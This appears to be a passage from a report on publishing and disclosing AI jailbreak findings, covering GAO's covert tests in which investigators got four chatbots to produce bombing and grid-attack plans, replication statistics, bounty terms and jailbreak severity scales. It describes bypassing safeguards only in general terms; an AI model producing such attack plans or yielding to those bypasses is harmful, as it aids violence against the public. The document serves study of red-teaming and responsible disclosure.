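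OpenAI wants evaluators to publish the claim, a description of the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods and the validity checks, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Evaluators can publish most of this even when they have to withhold the prompts. The number of attempts, the uncertainty intervals, the graders' error rates and the reasons for throwing out a result let readers judge how strong the evidence is while giving attackers little help.

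### GAO's covert tests

GAO ran the tests in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in the spring of 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, and released the report on 18 November. Experts helped GAO choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO then randomly assigned the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to the scenarios, two to each. It reported the results under the letters A to D, without saying which platform was which.

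All four produced a plan with a method and specific targets within 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO's main results table combines these three reactions in a single row, although they differ a lot in practice. An attacker can reword a refused request in seconds, while someone who loses an account has to open another and may have drawn attention.

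GAO's grading was unusually thorough. The investigators and their experts agreed which parts of the plans they could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They also found mistakes in the plans. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and that in another case high walls would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged all four plans sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. This tests harm better than any automated grader could, although it remains an expert judgement about plans that nobody carried out.

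How much the platforms added is less certain. GAO says on the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new and that the platforms assembled it in hours "rather than weeks or months". So the claimed benefit to an attacker is mostly time. The natural way to measure the time saved would be to give similar people the same assignment with only a search engine, but GAO's summary of its method mentions no such group. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

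GAO ran each test once. With one success in one run, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because at any lower rate a single run would have had less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding, and the upper end is 100% because an attack that always works would also have succeeded. A run here is a whole attempt by GAO's investigators, lasting up to 12 hours and including refusals, so the interval doesn't describe how often an individual prompt works.

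The four results together are more informative. If the average success rate across the four platforms were below 40%, the chance of four successes in four independent runs would be under 2.6% (0.4^4 ≈ 0.026). GAO's investigators could therefore probably get a plan from these platforms fairly often, on average, but one platform might have produced a plan nearly every time and another only rarely. Readers also can't use the tests to rank the companies, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario. Random assignment did prevent GAO from picking the platform it expected to be weakest for each scenario.

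GAO seems to have been open about these limits. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of news stories, notes that the report calls its sample not statistically significant. It also quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh, who said the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". A single failure is still enough to show that a safeguard does not always stop such requests, and GAO recorded four.

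### What the companies could check

GAO removed specific results and details of the models from the public report to prevent misuse. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic wrote to GAO that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

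These positions are compatible. Anthropic accepted that such a thing can happen, which its published statements about jailbreaks already implied, and withheld judgement on whether it happened in the way GAO described. To verify that, a company would need either the account names and times, to find the conversations in its logs, or the prompts and exact model version, to rerun the test. It can do neither with only a summary of the result. The public knows even less, because there are 24 ways to match the four platforms to the four letters. The anonymity keeps attackers from learning which platform gave which plan, but it also means that no company has to answer publicly for a particular result.

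Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continues to improve them. All four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. This is a fair point, because the report came out about seven months after the tests, and Anthropic, for instance, didn't release Claude Fable 5 until June. But it doesn't undermine what GAO found in the spring, and only a new test can show whether the newer models would do better. FAR.AI's July tests partly address that question, since they produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they didn't use GAO's scenarios or methods, and a single persistent user can still get past the safeguards of a model that resisted every universal jailbreak in a test.

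GAO, or another agency with access to its prompts, could settle much of this with a larger version of the same test. Ten runs for each combination of platform and scenario would make 80 runs. At up to 12 hours each, they would take at most 960 hours, or about 24 working weeks for one investigator. If a platform passed all ten runs of a scenario, its failure rate there would probably be below 26%, and if it failed all ten, the rate would probably be above 74%. The agency could publish those figures for each company without releasing any prompts, but it would first have to decide whether naming the weakest platform would do more to push its developer to fix it or to help attackers choose a target.

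## The case for publishing replications and the case for secrecy

Whether to name the weakest platform is one of several choices about how much to reveal. A developer that has replicated a finding about its own model could publish any of four things:

- The result: that the replication took place, who did it and whether the bypass worked.
- The protocol and statistics: the model version, the number of attempts, how the testers chose and graded the requests, and how uncertain the answer is.
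- The comparison: how other models did on the same requests.
- The technique: the prompts, code and settings that someone would need to repeat the bypass.

The second laboratory that tested Ines's phrasing got a model to help forge documents in 14 of 40 attempts. The result is that an outside laboratory confirmed the flaw, at a lower rate than Ines had reported. The protocol and statistics include the rules for choosing the 40 requests and the interval of 21% to 52%. If the laboratory also tested a rival's model, and that model helped in 30 of 40 attempts, the comparison would be between the two models' rates. The technique is Ines's phrasing. A forger could directly use only the phrasing, though the comparison would show which company's model to try first.

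| What the developer publishes | What readers can check | What an attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | That someone tested the claim | That a bypass of this kind exists, or that one attempt to repeat it failed |
| Protocol and statistics | Whether the test was large and careful enough | Roughly how many attempts a success takes |
| Comparison | Whether the flaw is peculiar to one model | Which model to attack |
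| Technique | Nearly everything, by running it | The attack itself |

Publication can involve several separate acts. People often argue for or against them all together, but most of their arguments apply strongly to one or two and weakly to the rest.

### Reasons to publish

Publication lets outside readers catch mistakes that both the original team and the developer missed, but these readers currently have little to work with. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that developers release alongside their models, often omit the methods behind outside assessments. Those assessments typically take place under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Readers can tell from the statistics that a test was too small or badly graded, but they need the prompts and answers to see that the requests were too easy. The prompts and answers needn't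 be public, because a few competent teams with no stake in the result will probably find most errors of this kind if they have the full record.

Other developers also need to hear about a flaw, because their models often share it. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a flaw to just one developer or to nobody. They propose a centre that would pass reports to everyone affected, and they warn that shared flaws make it riskier to report before a fix exists. Private messages can warn other developers without alerting attackers, but they reach only the companies that somebody knows about. Many firms build developers' models into their own products, often without the public's knowledge, so it is hard to list all the firms that might need a warning. A short public notice that a type of bypass works, without the technique, also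 reaches the firms missing from the list.

Publication can also give a company a reason to fix a flaw. If customers can see that a bypass works 35% of the time on its model and 2% of the time on a rival's, the company may lose sales until it improves. That pressure comes from comparing the success rates, and publishing the technique as well adds almost nothing to it.

Pressure can also produce a bad fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris argues that American developers are now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards, like the classifier Anthropic added after the Fable 5 dispute. She gives no measurements, and the pressure in that case came from export controls, not a publication. Still, her complaint is a good reason to publish the comparison with rival models alongside the result, since independent figures showing that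 those models could find the same bugs would have weakened the case for a stricter classifier.

The remaining argument for publishing is that governments would act on better evidence. Officials can usually ask for the technique in confidence, so nobody needs to publish it for them. Publishing everything else would let legislators, courts and outside experts check how officials had interpreted a finding, which nobody could do when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

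### Reasons for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers can read whatever a developer publishes. The risk is serious when a developer publishes the attack technique itself, since copying a prompt takes no skill. The best reply is that attackers already have plenty of techniques, some of which worked on Fable 5 the day it came out, but this doesn't apply to new techniques. Finding one that beats a well-defended model can take experts hours or weeks, and publishing it lets everyone else skip that work.

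Even the bare result can help an attacker, because it shows that a search will pay off. How much this matters depends on what attackers already believed. Attackers already assume that the leading models have some jailbreaks, so they learn little from confirmation that one exists. But if a company announced that it had broken a cipher people had trusted for decades, the announcement alone might lead many others to look for a way to break it.

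A second argument is that some flaws have no complete fix. A software company can publish the technique once a patch is out, but an AI developer might never have a complete patch. It could publish when it retires the model, though the weakness often survives in the next one. With an open-weight model, the technique works for as long as anyone keeps a copy. These are strong reasons to withhold the technique, perhaps indefinitely, but also to publish the result. A bank that might otherwise wait for a patch can limit which systems the model can reach if it knows the model will sometimes misbehave.

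Failed replications raise a different worry, that a list of attacks that didn't work shows attackers where the defences are weaker. Suppose a developer reports that it tried five of the ten known families of jailbreak and none worked. Attackers now know to start with the other five. If exactly one family works and an attacker tries them in random order, the average number they need to try drops from 5.5 to 3. That saves a little under half the effort, which matters if each family takes weeks to try but hardly matters if each takes an hour. Attackers can also find out what a safeguard blocks by sending requests themselves and noting which are refused. Moussouris suggests that even a refusal, or the lack of one, probably leaks information. A developer can give attackers less help by publishing how many families and attempts it tested without naming the families.

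The objection that companies will publish only the replications they like is harder to answer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. Developers had carried out 68% of these internally, and some outside evaluators had received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

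Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published test is honest. Suppose a bypass is real and a competent team has an 80% chance of confirming it. A developer that commissions five independent replications has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one that fails. If it publishes only the failure, readers see a sound test and wrongly conclude that the bypass doesn't work. They need to know about the other four tests, and more detail about the published one wouldn't tell them.

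The best remedy is to announce each replication before it starts and publish at least its result, as medical researchers are supposed to do with clinical trials. A developer could still run replications privately first and announce only the promising ones, so outsiders need to be able to start replications as well. Rival developers are useful because they usually have the opposite bias. Brundage and colleagues list the safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out on each other's systems among encouraging recent developments.

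### How companies responded to published findings

If publishing flaws gives companies a reason to fix them, companies should usually respond when outsiders publish one. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center released on 18 November 2026, examines whether they do. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

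They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk, and for each one they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

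The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They could document some uptake in government policy for just 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of findings counted as having no company response would include any where the company quietly retrained a classifier or announced a fix without crediting the report. Companies could therefore have acted on anywhere from 14% to 100% of the findings. The study also can't show how much difference publication makes, because all the findings came from published reports, with no unpublished ones for comparison.

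The list of 154 findings shows that companies seldom give the public a way to see whether they have acted. This weakens the argument that publicity alone will force fixes, since companies have apparently been able to leave most of these findings without a public answer. But it strengthens the case for developers' own replications. If a company had published a notice saying that it repeated the test, found the flaw and changed a particular safeguard, the finding would probably have come off the list. Such a notice would not need to reveal the technique. Casper and his co-authors want formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing them and checking the fixes, modelled on oversight in fields such as food, drugs and transport.

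### What disclosure did to software patching and attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure more directly for ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

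Vendors were slower to respond to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, which suggests that it matters who discloses a flaw. The study wasn't an experiment, so the flaws disclosed early may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, an effect of this size is fairly good evidence that disclosure makes vendors respond faster.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a secret flaw, then declined. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell, then slowly rose again. A patch discloses a flaw even if the vendor publishes nothing else, and the jump probably occurred because attackers studied what the patch changed and then targeted people who hadn't installed it.

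*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched data from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. It found 18, which attackers had used in secret for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. So secrecy had failed to protect the first victims, and disclosure then exposed far more people. Since attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, the study can't show what happens when someone discloses a flaw that no attacker has found.

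These results only partly carry over to AI models. Much of the danger after a software patch falls on people who are slow to install it. When a developer updates the classifier on a model it runs itself, every customer gets the new version at once, so publishing after a fix should be safer than it is for software. But the fix is usually partial, and the technique may still work on other companies' models or on open-weight ones. Publishing could then cause the jump in attacks without most of the protection. The Belfer Center's counts so far show little sign that the finding about patching speed carries over, although it might seem more likely to because it concerns how companies react to publicity.

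### The elliptic-curve seeds

In late 2026 Anthropic published one cryptographic discovery in full and, with OpenAI, withheld nearly everything about another.

The first concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers use to sign messages and prove their identity. Its users have to agree on the constants in certain equations. A US government standard adopted in 2000 derived some of them by hashing, or irreversibly scrambling, starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried enormous numbers of seeds until it found one that produced a secretly weak curve.

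Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published on 16 October, explained where the seeds came from. As Valsorda explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), someone fed the current time into an ordinary random number generator and took its output 20 bytes at a time, discarding any seed that didn't give a valid curve. For the curve known as P-256, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed used was the 1,842nd candidate. This replaced the best earlier story, that an NSA employee had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise and then forgotten the wording.

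Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked the claim by writing his own version of the algorithm. This check is about as conclusive as one can be, because each seed is 160 bits long and a wrong algorithm would have practically no chance of producing even one by accident. Anyone can run his code to repeat the check.

Valsorda also used the answer to calculate how many options the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. That is too few for the method two cryptographers had described for planting a weakness, which relied on 2^70 options, roughly a trillion times as many. The algorithm produces about twice as many valid seeds as the government published,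 and nobody has found a good explanation for the missing ones. Valsorda could allow for this in his calculation because he had the whole method.

Publishing everything was easy here because the method was no use to attackers. Anthropic has also published real attacks on cryptography when no working system was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES.

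The HAWK result was easier for outsiders to check than the AES result. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof could help confirm such a result, but an expert would still have to check that it proved the right theorem.

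### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

The second discovery became public on 2 December, when three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements.

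The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also writes that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA has since disputed such reports and said that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

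In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

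Many defenders could act on the result without understanding the attack. They can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and which the companies say is not affected by these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected the move to take several years. Defenders rarely have a ready replacement like this when a jailbreak is found.

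The secrecy still has drawbacks. An organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first. The Rupture Brief notes that Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and that the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect it. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 that Saturday but fell back by mid-afternoon.

Outsiders can't check the claims either. If both companies had found the same weaknesses, that would be a strong replication, but they say only that each found some. A company with a complete attack could prove it without revealing the method by breaking a key that an outsider had chosen. These companies probably can't do that, since VandeHei reports that they haven't cracked encryption and believe only that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

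Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who received the Turing Award in 2012, accepts some secrecy in such cases. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but readers can judge her argument without relying on her word.

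The best argument for a pause concerns theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Withheld discoveries can still be stolen from the computers that hold them, whereas a pause could stop them from being made at all. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. An early enough pause might have prevented the risk of theft, but it might also have deprived defenders of that time.

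Goldwasser's point about containment also implies that secrecy can work only for a limited time. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, others will probably find them too, so withholding the methods mainly allows time for the switch. Publishing the methods after the switch would still carry some risk, because anyone who has stored earlier encrypted messages might then be able to read them. In the meantime, the companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence and publish only whether they agree with the companies' assessment of the threat.

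## How a finding passes from the tester to the developer and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic discoveries to the government, but an independent tester who finds a jailbreak normally follows coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the model's developer. The developer confirms the flaw, rates its severity and fixes it. Other affected companies get a warning, somebody retests the fix, and the tester publishes. Researchers call the delay before publication an embargo.

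In ordinary computer security, an embargo usually has an end date. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in three systems for AI agents that buy and sell things. The researchers notified all three vendors on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo. They then published a version of the paper without the attack code or the exact location of the flaws. By that time, Google's reward programme had declined the reports about its system, and the other two vendors hadn't replied. The researchers could still plan to publish everything on 4 October because the deadline didn't depend on the vendors' cooperation.

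### One report, step by step

Suppose Ines wants to report the phrasing that got a company's model to help forge documents. She first has to find out where to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have such programmes at all. Google directs people to buttons in its products that let a user mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but not describe the method that produced the answer.

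Both writers test models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they would benefit from better reporting channels, but they also have first-hand experience of the existing ones. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats, so the writers overstate the problem when they say that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to send such findings.

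If Ines's report reaches the right team, the developer decides whether the finding is real. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, and decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Even an honest developer can easily misjudge a jailbreak, because an employee who tries Ines's phrasing only a few times may see only refusals and close the report. Ines should therefore state the success rate and how many attempts a fair check needs.

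The developer also rates the severity of the finding, often using a rubric that outsiders can't see. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even it finds that companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee to act. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. It may also have a legal reason not to reply, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone suing it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this could explain unanswered reports, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular one.

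Warning other developers is mostly up to Ines. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. If she contacts several companies, she should contact them on the same day, as the researchers who studied the payment systems did.

The developer then decides whether and when to ship a fix. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and a new team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The developer doesn't have to invite Ines to retest the fix. She can try new wordings from her own account, but probing for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, so she may lose the account.

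Ines decides whether to publish her finding unless she signed an agreement that restricts publication. If she entered a bounty programme, the terms may give the developer a permanent veto.

### What became of the 2025 proposals

In March 2025 a paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed remedies for several of these problems. Longpre and Appel summarise them:

- **A standard flaw report.** It would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates and carry tags to help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, it would also say how often the bad answers appear.
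- **Safe harbour.** A developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its rules for testing. Without such a promise, a ban on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection in the terms of service can frighten off legitimate testers.
- **Flaw bounties.** Developers would pay for reports of safety problems as well as conventional security bugs.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** It would receive reports and send them to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers and the websites that host models.

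The standard report has made the most progress. FLARE-AI, the common reporting system that several of the same researchers built, asks for six pieces of information and has room for up to 30. Longpre and colleagues had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and only two, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. Developers need to know this when deciding what to fix first.

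FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters can download the finished report and choose who receives it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy unless they ask it to send the report. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

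The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988, is one of the bodies connected to FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT's experts review reports from FLARE-AI and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also assign a flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This is much of what the proposed coordination centre would do, though it works only if AI developers cooperate.

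*Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes another scheme, a draft that Nvidia helped write, for exchanging findings about AI agents. A June 2026 executive order also provided for a federal vulnerability clearinghouse. Unless these schemes share reports, Ines will still have to work out whom to tell.

Developers have only partly adopted safe harbour and flaw bounties. As of May 2026, Anthropic's policy for security researchers promises not to take legal action against people who act in good faith, but Anthropic alone judges whether they did. The policy covers infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, though it gives an email address for reporting them, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone like Ines.

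OpenAI has a public bounty for safety problems, including AI agents that take harmful actions, but it excludes jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the exclusion covers jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information, and that OpenAI may reward someone who reports a flaw that directly enables harm to users and has a practical fix.

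### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for its own findings. The policy, last updated on 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon cause concrete harm by meaningfully helping malicious people, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Most are conventional security bugs, but Transluce includes a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days of that notice. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell them too.

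Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. For these, Transluce sets no notice period and may give no advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would protect the public. The distinction makes sense because attackers can use news of a new universal jailbreak, whereas news that a chatbot encourages delusions mostly helps customers choose a safer one.

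Jailbreaks fit this scheme awkwardly, because many have no complete fix. Under the definition alone, a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix would not count as a security vulnerability, and the developer would have no general expectation of advance notice. Transluce would presumably avoid that result by relying on the first of its five exceptions:

- It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially if nobody can repair the model.
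- It may keep back some of the attack prompts, so that it can use them later to test the fix.
- It may give no notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- A confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following the policy.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to offer safe harbour. But if Transluce published a serious flaw without warning, the developer's customers would bear much of the risk, so the threat to publish this way is more credible for behavioural flaws than for universal jailbreaks.

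### A common scale for severity

On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It published a fuller draft in July. Anthropic calls this the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and it runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Raters add up scores on four criteria:

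- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few answers that work.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
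- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Raters may raise that level, for example because no fix is likely soon or because combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it.

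A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when someone rates it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When nothing else could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Two invented findings show how the scoring works. The first is a prompt, already circulating on social media, that gets a model to point out common bugs in any code a user pastes in. The second is a technique that a specialist worked out over two months and has shared only with the developer. With constant skilled prompting, it gets the model to write working attacks on one difficult type of flaw that normally only top experts can exploit. The scores below assume all four criteria run from 0 to 4.

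| Criterion | Public bug-finding wording | Confidential attack-writing technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 or 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | CJS-0, or 8 + 1 = 9 up to 12 | 6 |

Raters could easily disagree about the public wording. One might give it 0 for capability gain because free scanners find the same bugs, while another might give it 1 because it saves a beginner some time. They could also disagree about ease of weaponization. The wording works on the first try, which suggests a 4, but the user still has to write the attack, which suggests a 1. Anthropic's draft supports both readings because it refers to the effort needed to produce "a working attack" but also describes the criterion as concerning skill at using language models.

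That single point for capability gain moves the public wording from the bottom of the scale to a higher total than the confidential technique, which is clearly more dangerous. Raters could correct this by raising the confidential technique's level, but they couldn't lower the public wording's. Adding the scores therefore seems a mistake, at least if all four criteria have the same range, because ease of use and wide availability matter much less when the jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing.

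Publishing a finding also changes its score. If the specialist published the technique, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and its total from 6 to 10, even though the model hadn't changed. Anyone using the scale to decide whether to publish should score the finding both as unpublished and as published.

CNAS proposed a different set of criteria on 26 June: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All except depth roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate criterion for depth, though it can matter a lot. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work.

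The idea has since spread beyond the companies that drafted the first version. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The forum includes OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name as a drafting partner in June. A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare, but a developer rating reports about its own model can still choose the lower of two defensible scores.

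### What a bounty winner may publish

Companies pay for the most serious jailbreaks mainly through private programmes, whose entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), while the most open programme for jailbreaks pays nothing.

| Programme | Reward | Who can take part | What the tester may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | That the programme exists and that they took part; anything else needs consent |
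| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Members of a private programme | Under the terms of the spring 2026 version, an NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 | None | Anyone, without an NDA | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives entrants free access to a version of its latest model for testing and grades their answers with an internal rubric. It bans disclosure, even of jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 in April 2026 for the first prompt to get all five of its biology questions answered without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward.

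A temporary ban on testers disclosing their findings is easy to defend, but the case for a permanent one is weaker. When Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch. Its own bounty hunters can't set Anthropic a similar deadline. The risk that an old jailbreak still works somewhere can justify keeping the exact prompts secret, but it doesn't justify permanently barring a tester from saying that they found a universal jailbreak and that the company fixed it.

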